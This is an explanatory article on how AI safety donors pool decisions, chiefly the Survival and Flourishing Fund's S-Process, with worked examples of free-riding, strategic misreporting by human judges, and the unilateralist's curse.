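# Collective mechanisms for allocating funding among AI safety projects

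## The problem of dividing one budget among many safety projects

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Private donors pay for much of it, and they often disagree about which projects to fund. Since 2019, some of them have left the decision to a collective procedure. In the "S-Process" of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a panel of judges estimates the value of each project and an algorithm calculates the grants. In other procedures, community members vote with points or ranked ballots. Other donors have matched small gifts from the public or given trusted individuals budgets to spend as they see fit. Each procedure is an *allocation rule*, which turns participants' stated preferences into an amount of money for each project.

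The sums at stake have grown fast. As of 1 November 2026, Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from an online grant platform, lists thirteen funders whose expected donations for the year add up to about $1.85 billion. That total overstates the money for AI safety, because $1 billion of it is the budget for all catastrophic risks at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy, by far the largest funder), and some gifts may be counted twice where one funder gives through another. Manifund also warns that many entries are best guesses. Collective rules govern only roughly 6 per cent of the total: $64 million from SFF, about $45 million from Lightcone Commons, a platform that opened in July 2026 and lets several funders share a set of judges, and $8 million from Manifund itself. Some of this money goes to causes other than AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a tally based on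 a brief look at the websites of 89 organisations, puts AI's share of SFF's 2025 money at 86 per cent.

### Who takes part, and why they pool

A *funder* is the person or body whose money the rule allocates. Judges, or voters in a ballot, state how much they value each project, and the projects apply for the money. In the 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), twelve judges, whom SFF calls Recommenders, advised one funder, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). Two years earlier, six judges had advised two funders, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). These roles can overlap. A small donor whose gift attracts matching money is both funder and voter, and a foundation that joins Lightcone Commons can enter its own staff as judges.

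Judging projects takes more time than most donors have. In his launch post, *Lightcone Commons* (2026), Oliver Habryka, who runs the platform, tells funders to set aside about 50 hours if they want to choose projects themselves. He suggests about 10 hours for reading the judges' work and choosing among them, and says two or three can be enough for a funder who brings a judge they already trust. Habryka has an interest in promoting the platform, but judges also report that evaluation takes a lot of time. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has served on four SFF panels, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the 2026 round had over 200 applications and a nominal workload of 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application before any meetings. He has consistently spent more than the nominal hours, sometimes several times more. Spending 50 hours on evaluation makes no sense for small donors, such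 as the 2,171 people who gave $1.5 million, about $690 each, to the philanthropic adviser Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund in 2025.

Few people know the field well enough to judge it. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) guesses that 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. Habryka adds that applicants have strong reasons to oversell themselves, that information about them is scattered across the internet, and that an outsider can rarely tell how much more money a project could use. But once an evaluation is finished, a second donor can use it with almost no extra work. SFF relied on this when it published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), which lists recommendations beyond what Tallinn was funding.

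Donors also want many of the same things. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), an announcement by a safety research organisation, lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among its principal supporters. Each had reason to care how much the others would give.

### The waiting game

Even donors who agree completely can waste money. In an example from *Philanthropic coordination*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum wiki, two donors have $10,000 each and like the same two charities, each of which can use $10,000. If each donor picks a charity at random, half the time they both pick the same one and the other gets nothing. The donors could avoid this by calling each other before they give.

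It would not solve the problem when the donors share a first choice but differ about the second. Suppose Alice and Bob each have $100,000, and both like project X, which can use exactly $100,000. Alice also likes Y, Bob also likes Z, and neither cares about the other's second choice. Fully funding X is worth 3 to each of them, and $100,000 for their own second choice is worth 1.

| What they do | Value to Alice | Value to Bob |
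|---|---|---|
| Alice pays for X, Bob funds Z | 3 | 4 |
| Alice funds Y, Bob pays for X | 4 | 3 |
| Both send everything to X | 3 | 3 |
| Alice funds Y, Bob funds Z | 1 | 1 |
| Each pays half of X and gives the rest to their own second choice | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Alice and Bob both value project X, but each does best when the other pays for it. Alice is *free-riding* if she withholds support from X because she expects Bob to fund it. If she knew that Bob would never pay, she would pay herself. It therefore helps her to commit her money to another project, Y, before Bob decides, or to hide her plans until he has given. Bob has the same incentives, and if both act on them, X gets nothing.

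How often that happens depends on how much they care about X. Suppose neither can see what the other is doing, and each pays the whole bill or none of it. If Alice pays, she gets 3 for certain. If she doesn't, she gets 1 plus 3 times the probability that Bob pays. These are equal when Bob pays with probability 2/3. If both pay with that probability, neither has a reason to change, and X goes unfunded one time in nine. If X were worth only 1.5 to each of them, it would go unfunded four times in nine.

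The temptation is even stronger if Y and Z are the donors' favourites and X is second for both. Suppose X is worth 0.8 to each of them and the other values stay the same. Whatever the other donor does, Alice does better to fund Y and Bob does better to fund Z, so each ends up with 1. If each had put half their money into X and the rest into their favourite, each would have ended up with 1.3.

GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”*, a December 2014 post about global health charities, describes a real case. A donor had privately told GiveWell, which recommends charities to the public, that they planned to give $1 million to the deworming charity SCI. GiveWell thought SCI should raise a total of $6.3 million, while the donor would have supported a total of up to $8.3 million. If GiveWell had acted fully on this information, it would have steered $1 million of other people's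 money elsewhere, and SCI would have ended with about $6.3 million, as if the donor had given nothing. If the donor had kept quiet and given last, SCI would have ended with $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target halfway between, at $6.8 million, because it didn't want to encourage donors to hide their plans.

GiveWell proposes that Alice and Bob each pay half. Splitting works less well over several years. *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (Reflective Disequilibrium, 2016) points out that if a large donor covers a fixed percentage of a charity's gap each year and the unfilled part carries over, a small donor's gift today reduces what the large donor pays next year.

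Half each is also hard to defend when one donor cares much more about X. Cotton-Barratt and Leather, in *Summary of findings*, a piece of preliminary work from 2016, worked out what two bargainers would settle on. Let *s* be the value of X to Alice and *t* its value to Bob, on the scale used above. If Alice pays a share *a* of the bill, she gains *s* − *a* compared with the outcome in which X gets nothing, and Bob gains *t* − (1 − *a*). The Nash bargaining solution, a standard account of what rational bargainers agree on, is the split that makes the product of those two gains as large as possible:

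*a* = (1 + *s* − *t*) / 2

with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1. If both values are 3, each donor pays half. If Alice's is 3 and Bob's is 2.5, Alice pays three quarters. The trouble is that only Bob knows his own figure. If it is really 3 and he claims 2.5, he saves $25,000, which he can give to Z.

Real donors may be less calculating than this. In *Let George Do It*, an economics experiment, some subjects would do a costly good deed only if nobody else was available, which is the attitude behind the waiting game, but others preferred to do it themselves. Hoffman, in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, objects to the adversarial framing, arguing that a large funder has no reason to act as though other donors were withholding their money if they haven't started to. I doubt either is a reason to ignore the problem, since judges with no money of their own at stake can free-ride too.

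Habryka, who helped build the S-Process, told Manifund's founder Austin Chen in 2026 that a judge may avoid ranking a project highly because they expect other judges to recommend it. He wants the funder to decide last, partly so that somebody checks for this.

### What a rule has to settle

An allocation rule must specify whose judgment counts and how much weight it gets. The funder of an S-Process round can send more money through one judge than another, whereas a ballot may give every voter the same weight. The rule must also specify how people express the strength of their preferences. A ranked ballot records that a voter prefers P to Q but not by how much, while points can record both. Finally, the rule must turn these preferences into dollar amounts. It could give the winner the whole budget, divide the money in proportion to support, or fund one project after another until the money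 runs out.

The ballot format, the weight given to each voter and the rule for dividing the money can each change the result. Suppose ten voters each split 100 points between two projects, P and Q. Six slightly prefer P and give it 51 points and Q 49. The other four care only about Q and give it all 100. If only first choices count, P leads by six to four, and a rule that funds only the winner gives Q nothing. If the points are added up, Q leads by 694 to 306, and a rule that divides the money in proportion gives Q 69 per cent. If the four are specialists whose ballots count double, Q also leads on first choices, by eight to six.

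The allocation problem also depends on who owns the money. *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preference Domains* (2024), a theoretical paper, distinguishes *budget aggregation*, in which each participant proposes a division of a common budget and a rule merges the proposals, from *donor coordination*, in which participants contribute their own money. Participants in budget aggregation can misstate their preferences but, unlike donors, can't withhold the money.

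### Honest ballots

A rule is *strategyproof* if no participant can gain by misstating their preferences. The bargaining formula is not strategyproof, as Bob's $25,000 shows. Neither is an ordinary vote in which the candidate with the most first choices wins. Suppose 40 voters favour P, 35 favour Q, and 25 favour R with Q as their second choice. P wins if everyone votes honestly, but R's supporters can make Q win instead by pretending that Q is their favourite.

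The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, proved independently by Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975, covers rules that pick a single winner from voters' rankings without any element of chance, where at least three candidates can win and voters may submit any ranking. Under every such rule, either one voter is a dictator who can always choose the winner, or a voter can sometimes gain by ranking dishonestly. Majority voting between two candidates falls outside the theorem and is strategyproof. So is drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice, though that leaves a great deal to luck. The theorem does not show how often voters could gain by ranking dishonestly, or how much they would need to know about the other ballots to do so.

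A grant round usually divides a budget instead of choosing one winner, and people's preferences about budgets tend to have some structure. Suppose three voters want project X to get 20, 50 and 80 per cent of a budget, with the rest going to Y, and each prefers a result closer to their own figure. If the rule takes the average, X gets 50 per cent, but the voter who wants 80 can raise that to about 57 by claiming to want 100. If the rule takes the median, X also gets 50 per cent, but that voter can't raise it by exaggerating. So with two projects, there is a rule under which voters can't gain by misreporting their preferences and no single voter dictates the result. Taking the median for each project can fail with three projects. If each of three voters wants the whole budget to go to a different project, every median is zero and no project is funded. Budget division therefore needs its own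 theoretical results, which depend heavily on the assumptions made about preferences. *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preference Domains*, for instance, covers only a particular family of preferences, each built around one ideal division.

### Projects that drop out

A project can be eliminated from a round because the count shows too little support for it. It can also withdraw, regardless of the count, because it closes, the organisers disqualify it, or someone else funds it first.

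Fund closures and withdrawn recommendations were fairly common in 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund, a long-standing source of small AI safety grants, closed in August, and Longview announced the end of its Emerging Challenges Fund. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* describes the consequences for Giving What We Can, which had been directing donors to such funds. The Long-Term Future Fund had a successor with a similar remit, but Giving What We Can decided that its evaluation of the old fund provided too little information about the new one, which had a different team and scope, so its support did not pass automatically to the successor. SFF also withdrew a recommendation on 3 October, three days after publishing it, because of public statements by the recipient.

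Getting funded elsewhere is like a milder form of withdrawal, and often only a partial one. Some people on Lightcone Commons have budgets they can use to fund projects immediately, between rounds. If one of them gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to that project goes back into the giver's budget.

A rule has to specify what happens to an eliminated project's support. If that support is lost, voters learn to abandon any project that looks weak, however much they like it. A *transfer* reduces that pressure by moving the support to the voter's other choices. The rule also needs a separate provision for withdrawal, which can happen at any time, including after the count. Without one, the organisers can decide the winner by choosing how to replace the withdrawn project. Suppose nine voters rank three projects for a single grant. Four put P first. Three rank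 Q first, then R, then P. Two rank R first, then Q, then P. R has the fewest first choices, so it is eliminated, its two ballots move to Q, and Q beats P by five to four. Then Q finds other funding and withdraws. If the organisers pass the grant to the runner-up, P gets it. If they recount the ballots as though Q had never stood, Q's three ballots go to R, and R beats P by five to four.

The same question arises when a project needs no more money. GiveWell had promised to pass on certain donations to its top charities in fixed proportions, and in 2014 it had to decide what to do with a charity's share once that charity had reached its maximum. On Lightcone Commons, each judge submits an order of priority covering much more money than they expect to direct, so that the software can recalculate the grants from stored preferences if a funder's budget or anyone's order changes.

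## 2019–2021: How the S-Process turns judges' estimates into grants

In 2019 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) took over much of the grantmaking of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research on threats to humanity's survival. By the last quarter of that year it was using the S-Process to divide money. According to SFF's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*, Andrew Critch (an AI safety researcher at Berkeley), Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed the procedure. The "S" stands for "simulation", because judges and funders can try different inputs and see which grants would result before deciding.

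All three also took part. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) lists Critch and Habryka among the six recommenders, and Tallinn and SFF itself as the two funders. Much of the money went to work outside AI safety. The largest combined sum, $300,000, went to the Longevity Research Institute, while Ought, a non-profit working on AI and reasoning, got $250,000.

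The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb joined as a funder in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round for the first half of 2020, and he was also one of its recommenders (*SFF-2020-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2020). The totals below add up the grants listed in the fund's announcements and are approximate, because the lists leave out some grants and a few listed grants may have fallen through.

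| Round | Funders | Grants listed | Tallinn's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | Tallinn, SFF | $2.0 million | 54% |
| First half of 2020 | Tallinn, SFF, McCaleb | $1.8 million | 51% |
| Second half of 2020 | Tallinn, SFF, McCaleb | $3.6 million | 75% |
| First half of 2021 | Tallinn, McCaleb | $9.8 million | 98% |
| Second half of 2021 | Tallinn, McCaleb, the Casey and Family Foundation | $9.6 million | 92% |

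Critch, Tallinn and Habryka designed the S-Process for several funders who wanted to fund the same things, but by 2021 it was mostly a way for one donor to spread his decisions across six judges.

### From a curve to a grant

A recommender starts by reading applications and drawing a *marginal value function* for each project, a curve that shows how much good the next dollar would do given the money the project already has. SFF mentions these curves in its announcements but doesn't explain how recommenders draw them. Participants describe three settings in the app: the value of the first dollar, the number of dollars that would be useful at all, and the shape of the curve between those two points.

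The simplest shape is a straight line. If the first dollar is worth *a* and money stops being useful at *m* dollars, then the next dollar to a project that already has *x* dollars is worth

*v*(*x*) = *a*(1 − *x*/*m*)

The value of a whole grant is the area under the curve. If the curve is a straight line, a project that gets half the money it could use does three quarters of the good it could do. A recommender can bend the curve outward if the project needs nearly all the money before its plans work, or inward if the first few thousand dollars matter far more than the rest. Raising *m* makes the line fall more slowly, so a project that can credibly claim it could use more money tends to get more, as applicants soon learned.

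The values have no fixed unit. The algorithm compares each recommender's numbers only with each other, so multiplying them all by ten does not change the result or let that recommender direct more money. However, a 10 from one recommender and a 10 from another may represent very different amounts of good, and the algorithm cannot account for the difference.

By late 2021, recommenders could also draw a curve for an imaginary organisation called "hold", which represented keeping the money until a later round. If the next dollar was worth more held than given to any real project, the money went back to the funders.

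The algorithm turns the curves into grants by going from one recommender to the next and using each one's curves to decide where that person's money should go. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcements from 2019 to 2021 omit this step, but its announcement for the second half of 2023 confirms it. In 2021, each turn allocated $1,000 to the project whose next dollar was most valuable on that recommender's curves. The algorithm then counted that $1,000 as money the project already had when it used the other recommenders' curves. A recommender who values a project highly may therefore never fund it, because others have given it enough by the time it would be that recommender's best option.

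Recommenders then argue about the results and change their curves. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) describes this revision, which the two earlier announcements had left out. Participants were still using a spreadsheet then. SFF's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) mentions an app, and the software later highlighted the projects on which recommenders disagreed most. In late 2021 the panel met four times, for hours at a time, and voted on what to discuss. By 2023 SFF was using approval voting for this, which let each recommender back as many topics as they liked. The curves became final at the end of the last meeting.

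Funders also draw curves, one for each recommender. Suppose a funder has $200,000 and thinks that the first dollar through recommender 1 is worth 10, with the value falling in a straight line to 0 at $200,000. The first dollar through recommender 2 is worth 8, falling in a straight line to 0 at $160,000. The algorithm sends each small sum through the recommender with the higher current value, so recommender 1 directs the first $40,000. The two values are then equal, and the algorithm splits the remaining $160,000 evenly. Recommender 1 ends up directing $120,000 and recommender 2 directs $80,000, at which point another dollar through either would be worth 4 to the funder. In the second round of 2021, the recommender who directed the most money directed roughly twice as much as the one who directed the least.

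When there are several funders, each has their own curves and budget, and one project can receive money from all the funders. In the first half of 2020, for example, the website LessWrong got $290,000 from SFF, $110,000 from Tallinn and $30,000 from McCaleb.

Finally, the funders review the result and change what they like, as all of the announcements from these years allow. They can also use what they learned from the round to make grants the algorithm did not recommend, and they can talk to recommenders privately at any time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added in early 2020 that it might have chosen at random among the last few grants that didn't fit into the budget.

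### Two recommenders and three projects

Suppose recommenders 1 and 2 have $100,000 each and take turns giving very small sums. Both value the first dollar to project X at 10, with the value falling in a straight line to 0 at $100,000. Only recommender 1 values project Y, at 8 for the first dollar, falling to 0 at $200,000. Only recommender 2 values project Z, at 6 for the first dollar, falling to 0 at $150,000.

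| Each has spent | Recommender 1's latest gifts | Recommender 2's latest gifts | X has | Y has | Z has |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $10,000 to X | $10,000 to X | $20,000 | $0 | $0 |
| $30,000 | $20,000 to Y | $20,000 to X | $40,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| $100,000 | $70,000 to Y | $20,000 to X, $50,000 to Z | $60,000 | $90,000 | $50,000 |

Both recommenders start by giving to X. Once X has $20,000, its next dollar is worth 8, the same as the first dollar to Y, so recommender 1 switches to Y. Recommender 1 never returns to X, because recommender 2 is still giving to X, which lowers the value of X's next dollar faster than Y's falls. When X reaches $40,000, its next dollar is worth 6, the same as the first dollar to Z. From then on, recommender 2 gives $2 to X for every $5 to Z, which keeps the next dollar to each equally valuable.

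When the money runs out, recommender 2's next dollar would be worth 4 in either X or Z. Recommender 1's would be worth 4.4 in Y and 4 in X. Neither would want to move their last dollar to another project. Both value X equally, but recommender 2 has paid $50,000 of X's $60,000.

If the funder uses the curves from the previous example, recommender 1 directs $120,000 and recommender 2 directs $80,000. X then gets about $58,800, Y $94,300 and Z $46,900. The extra $20,000 for recommender 1 gives Y only $4,300 more, because recommender 1 now spends $40,000 before recommender 2 spends anything, and so pays about $25,700 of X's grant instead of $10,000. The recommender the funder trusts most can therefore end up paying for the projects that everybody likes.

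### Hiding an interest in X

Suppose the budgets are equal again, but recommender 1 pretends to see no value in X. All of recommender 1's $100,000 goes to Y. Recommender 2 has to fund X alone and therefore starts funding Z later. X gets about $57,100, Y $100,000 and Z about $42,900.

Lying instead of reporting honestly raises the total area under recommender 1's true value curves from 978 to 1,008, or 3 per cent, with money in thousands of dollars. X loses only $2,900, because recommender 2 replaces most of what recommender 1 withheld. Z loses $7,100. Recommender 2's total falls from 670 to 629.

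Recommender 2 could play the same trick, and the outcomes then look like this:

| What they report | Value to recommender 1 | Value to recommender 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 978 | 670 |
| Only recommender 1 hides X | 1,008 | 629 |
| Only recommender 2 hides X | 729 | 737 |
| Both hide X | 600 | 400 |

This is the waiting game that Alice and Bob played with their own money, so the S-Process is not strategyproof. X gets nothing if both recommenders hide their interest in it, and both do much worse than if they had been honest.

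To profit from the lie, recommender 1 has to be fairly sure that recommender 2 will pay for X. The simulation makes that easier to judge because it shows recommenders roughly where the money will go while they can still change their curves. The main check is the funder, who can ask for an explanation or send less money through recommender 1 if they praised X in a meeting but valued it at zero on their curve.

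### When X withdraws

Suppose instead that both recommenders report honestly and X then withdraws. All of recommender 1's money now goes to Y and all of recommender 2's goes to Z, so each project gets $100,000. Nobody has to vote again, since the curves already show where each recommender would put the money next.

X's $60,000 goes back to the recommenders who had directed it, not to whichever remaining project is most popular overall. Recommender 1 gets $10,000 and passes it to Y, while recommender 2 gets $50,000 and passes it to Z. The next dollar is then worth 4 to recommender 1 in Y and only 2 to recommender 2 in Z. This doesn't show that moving money from Z to Y would do more good, because the recommenders' scales may differ. The funder would have to make that judgment by changing the curves for the two recommenders.

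The same calculation can account for money a project gets elsewhere. If an outside donor gives X $60,000 before the round begins, the algorithm starts X at that point on the curve, where the next dollar is worth 4. X then gets only about $14,300 more, Y gets $100,000 and Z gets about $85,700. X ends up only $14,300 better off than it would have been without the gift, and the rest of the benefit goes to Y and Z. That avoids overfunding X, but a donor who cares only about X would do better to wait until the round is over. The Survival and Flourishing Fund made this kind of correction in 2023, when it first settled the amounts for Lightspeed Grants, a parallel programme with many of the same applicants, and then fed them into its own round.

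All this requires someone to rerun the calculation. In its announcements from 2019 to 2021, SFF warned that some grants might not happen for practical reasons, but the announcements contain no rule for what happens to the money. The stored curves can also show how the recommenders would allocate a larger budget, as in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024).

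### One enthusiast is enough

Every announcement since 2019 includes the same warning that the S-Process tends to fund projects that at least one recommender is excited about, rather than projects that all of them are excited about, and that the grants do not represent the panel's average opinion. This is because recommenders take turns allocating money, each giving to the projects at the top of their own list, and the other recommenders' low opinions don't reduce those amounts.

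Suppose six recommenders have $100,000 each, and each has a different favourite project that nobody else values. The first dollar to a favourite is worth 8, and the value of each further dollar falls steadily to 0 at $200,000. All six also like a seventh project, whose first dollar is worth 3 to each of them, falling to 0 at $300,000. Even after a recommender has given $100,000 to a favourite, the next dollar there would be worth 4, more than the first dollar to the seventh project, so the seventh project gets nothing.

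All six recommenders would be better off if each moved $10,000 from their favourite to the seventh project. Each would lose 42 units of value but gain 162, because the project would receive $60,000 in all. But if only one recommender moved $10,000, that recommender would lose 42 and gain less than 30. So even when everyone reports honestly, turn-taking can leave a widely liked project short of money. The problem shrinks as budgets grow, since recommenders eventually finish funding their favourites and move down their lists.

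The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) later data show both sides of this. In 2024 SFF added a simulated recommender that used the average of all the human recommenders' curves. *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists three organisations, History Lab, Pour Demain and The Future Society, for which the three human panels recommended nothing and the simulated average recommended a total of $194,000. The Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own rules, had the opposite result. One of the three human panels recommended $119,000 for it, while the other two and the simulated average recommended nothing.

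For a donor who wants to back unusual ideas, the Charter Cities result is a reason to use the S-Process. A proposal that could matter a great deal often looks foolish to most readers, and averaging their scores would rank it low. If one recommender has spent ten hours on an application that the other five only skimmed, averaging would also dilute the informed opinion with guesses. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka says Tallinn recruits people he respects whose views differ and gives them a lot of latitude. Habryka mentions longevity research and advocacy for the legal rights of rivers among the results.

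The design also makes conflicts of interest less harmful to applicants. A recommender with a conflict can't direct money to the organisation concerned, but any other recommender can. Habryka was on the panel for the round reported in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). That round gave $880,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which he runs. His recusal would have removed one of six possible votes for Lightcone under a majority vote, whereas under the S-Process one enthusiastic recommender with a large budget among the other five could be enough to fund it. A sceptic may find that less reassuring, since the other five knew him and were working with him on the panel.

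### The unilateralist's curse

The argument against this design is that the most optimistic judge decides. When several people can each act alone, based on imperfect estimates of an action's value, the action happens if even one of them overestimates it enough. Philosophers call this the *unilateralist's curse*. It can lead to harmful grants even if everyone involved is careful and well-meaning.

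Suppose a project would do some harm, with a true value of −1, and each recommender's estimate has a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single recommender would think the project worthwhile 16 per cent of the time. If six recommenders make independent errors, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them would think it worthwhile. With twelve, the chance is 87 per cent. The average of six estimates would be positive less than 1 per cent of the time.

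These figures overstate the danger for a real round. A recommender has to think the project is better than the other uses of the money, and recommenders who read the same application and know each other tend to make some of the same mistakes. Still, adding recommenders makes the curse worse. The curves also stop at zero, so the algorithm treats a project that a recommender thinks would do harm the same as one they think would achieve nothing.

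Whether the curse outweighs the benefit depends on why recommenders disagree. If they differ only because of random error, averaging is clearly better. In the example above, it would block nearly every harmful project and still approve a project with a true value of +1 more than 99 per cent of the time. If they differ because one of them knows something the others don't, averaging can be the worse rule. If one recommender correctly values a project at 4 and five who don't understand it each guess −1, the average is slightly below zero and a good project gets nothing. Disagreements about values are harder still, because there is no true figure for the average to approach. Real panels presumably have all three kinds of disagreement at once, and readers can't tell them apart from a list of final grants.

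### What can stop an enthusiast

A recommender who thinks a grant would do harm can first try to talk its supporter out of it. This sometimes worked in late 2021, when several organisations that some recommenders had been inclined to fund lost that support after others objected. But it depends on the supporter being willing to listen and on somebody noticing the problem in time.

SFF also let recommenders object in public, and it changed the method several times. In the 2019 round, any recommender could veto the panel's endorsement of a grant. A vetoed grant could still be funded, but it was left off the list of endorsed recommendations, so the public could know less about the grants that a recommender had found most objectionable. SFF promised to disclose grants from its own budget on its homepage anyway, but made no such promise for Tallinn's grants.

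The recommenders in the first round of 2020 voted unanimously to abolish the veto. It returned in the second round of 2020 and the first round of 2021, but the panel in the second round of 2021 unanimously gave it up again. Some panel members had realised that if they could veto a grant, not doing so would look like approval. Giving up the veto let SFF publish the grants without making recommenders answer for their colleagues' choices.

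By the first half of 2022, SFF had found a better solution, which was to publish the disputed grant with an asterisk for each recommender who wished to disendorse it. SFF's list for that round has 32 grants and one asterisk, beside $100,000 for the Earth Law Center, which campaigns for legal rights for nature. SFF's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) has none, and neither does the announcement for the second half of 2023. In 2024 the Charter Cities Institute got two. Other donors can see from an asterisk that a recommender objected, which is useful to them, but the grant amount stays the same. Asterisks may be rare because recommenders seldom saw real harm in a grant, and recommenders may also have disliked criticising a colleague's choice in public.

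Only the funder can stop a grant. Tallinn could cut it in the final adjustments, or lower his curve for the recommender behind it, which would also take money away from that recommender's other choices. This safeguard works only if he knows enough about the project to overrule a judge he chose.

A funder can also overrule the panel to increase a grant. In 2023, Tallinn gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before the round finished. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the S-Process then recommended $223,000.

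## 2021: What the S-Process rewarded in applicants and judges

Zvi Mowshowitz joined his first SFF panel in the second half of 2021 and then published a long account of it. He and five other recommenders had $9.6 million to allocate. Only Mowshowitz, Habryka and the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes made their names public.

Tallinn listed possible judges, asked who was willing, and chose the six partly at random. He wanted a variety of views and a mix of new and returning judges. He asked them to promote long-term survival and flourishing as the funders, mainly Tallinn himself, would understand those goals. Each judge therefore had to decide how much to rely on their own worldview and how much on Tallinn's.

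### Plenty of money, little time

The panel clearly had few hours per application, though Mowshowitz doesn't give a figure. Only some applications were investigated, usually by one person for at most a few hours. For the rest, judges relied on what they already thought of an organisation or on what earlier funders had decided. He says some six- and seven-figure grants were made after remarkably little investigation.

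His own decisions support this. He lost his notes on PrivateARPA, a plan to fund ambitious science, and worries that he rejected it based on other people's impressions. He first thought that Ought, the AI non-profit from the 2019 round, was doing harm, because its research assistant would mostly speed up shallow work. Then he read a comment by Jessica Taylor that didn't fit his understanding of Ought, so he asked her about it. She explained that Ought was testing a theory of how to build AI that does what people want. He dropped his objection but stopped looking into Ought, because he was sure he wouldn't be the one to fund it.

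That is a sensible way to ration time, and he says the whole panel concentrated on decisions that could still change the result. But it makes the stored curves less reliable when a grant falls through or the budget grows, because the panel may not have carefully checked the curves of the next projects in line.

Money was much less scarce. Mowshowitz believes that any one of the six judges, given the whole budget, would have returned a substantial part of it. Together they spent nearly all of it only because each found different projects worth funding. An applicant in this round didn't even need the lone enthusiast that the Survival and Flourishing Fund usually warns about. It was mostly enough to convince one judge that funding the project was better than leaving the money unspent.

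Mowshowitz's list of what the process rewarded begins with applying, which he considered an excellent bet because applications took little effort to write and the average grant was large. One group applied even though rejection was almost certain. It was rejected, but he thought it had been right to try. The ease of applying also attracted a proposal to take children in Flint, Michigan, fly fishing. He still thought that worthy organisations applied too rarely, and he brought one in himself, Emergent Ventures India, which makes grants to talented individuals and is not an AI safety project.

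### Why asking for more paid

Recommenders had to enter the point at which money stops being useful to a project, and the obvious place to look for it was the applicant's own budget. Suppose a recommender has money to spare and uses the default straight line, which starts at *a* and reaches zero at *m* dollars, while a dollar in "hold" is worth *h*. The recommender keeps giving until the project's next dollar is worth no more than a held one, so the project gets

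*m*(1 − *h*/*a*)

The grant is proportional to *m*, so an applicant who persuades the judge to double *m* doubles the grant, even if the judge's opinion of the project hasn't improved.

| Project | Grant if a held dollar is worth 5 | Grant if a held dollar is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First dollar worth 10, room for $200,000 | $100,000 | $180,000 |
| First dollar worth 20, room for $200,000 | $150,000 | $190,000 |
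| First dollar worth 10, room for $400,000 | $200,000 | $360,000 |

When the alternative uses of money are poor, as in the right-hand column, doubling the judge's enthusiasm adds only $10,000, while claiming twice as much room for more funding adds $180,000.

Mowshowitz gives the example of a charity that can use $200,000. If it says it has no plans for more, a judge who enters $200,000 will end up giving it less. If it can describe some use for another $200,000, even just not having to raise money next year, the judge can enter $400,000 and the charity has a good chance of getting at least the $200,000 it needs. Mowshowitz regretted not giving more to the Topos Institute, a group of mathematicians whose AI safety application was among those that excited him most. He blamed the default curves and the fact that Topos had asked for only a reasonable amount.

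A judge can correct for this by bending the curve outward, so that the value stays high until just before $200,000. Mowshowitz considered an extreme bend a hack and rather dishonest, because the judge would be choosing the grant first and then finding a curve to produce it. The panel made some adjustments, but he thought they were nowhere near enough. SFF was planning to let recommenders draw any falling curve, which would make the correction easier but would not stop the applicant's figure from anchoring the judge's.

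The effect is stronger with six judges. A project keeps receiving money as long as one judge has money left and thinks it can use more, so the highest estimate of *m* tends to determine how much it gets. Mowshowitz saw this with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which works on feeding people after a nuclear war. The judges disagreed about how much ALLFED could use, and it received the largest of their figures.

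Applicants still needed a credible plan for the money, and asking for less did improve their chance of getting the full request, or anything at all. But an organisation that had claimed to need the money then came under pressure to spend it, because unspent grants make the next request harder to justify. The panel told a few recipients not to rush to spend their grants, but Mowshowitz was unsure whether they would believe it.

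In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi, 2025) recalls struggling to find worthy applications in 2021, but finding plenty in 2024 and even more in 2025. Stronger competition raises the value of the next-best use of money, which moves a round towards the left-hand column, where enthusiasm matters more. Doubling *m* still doubles the grant there. Time was as short as ever, and Mowshowitz calls heavy reliance on rules of thumb inevitable.

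### Familiar, well connected and harmless

Several other items on his list follow from the shortage of time. A judge who has only a few minutes to put numbers on an unknown project will find it easier if the project fits a known cause and has a standard explanation of how it helps. Mowshowitz noticed this with groups that promised papers on AI policy. He expected little from most of them, but others on the panel tended to accept that such papers had some effect. Applicants without a familiar explanation had to persuade the judges that their work would help.

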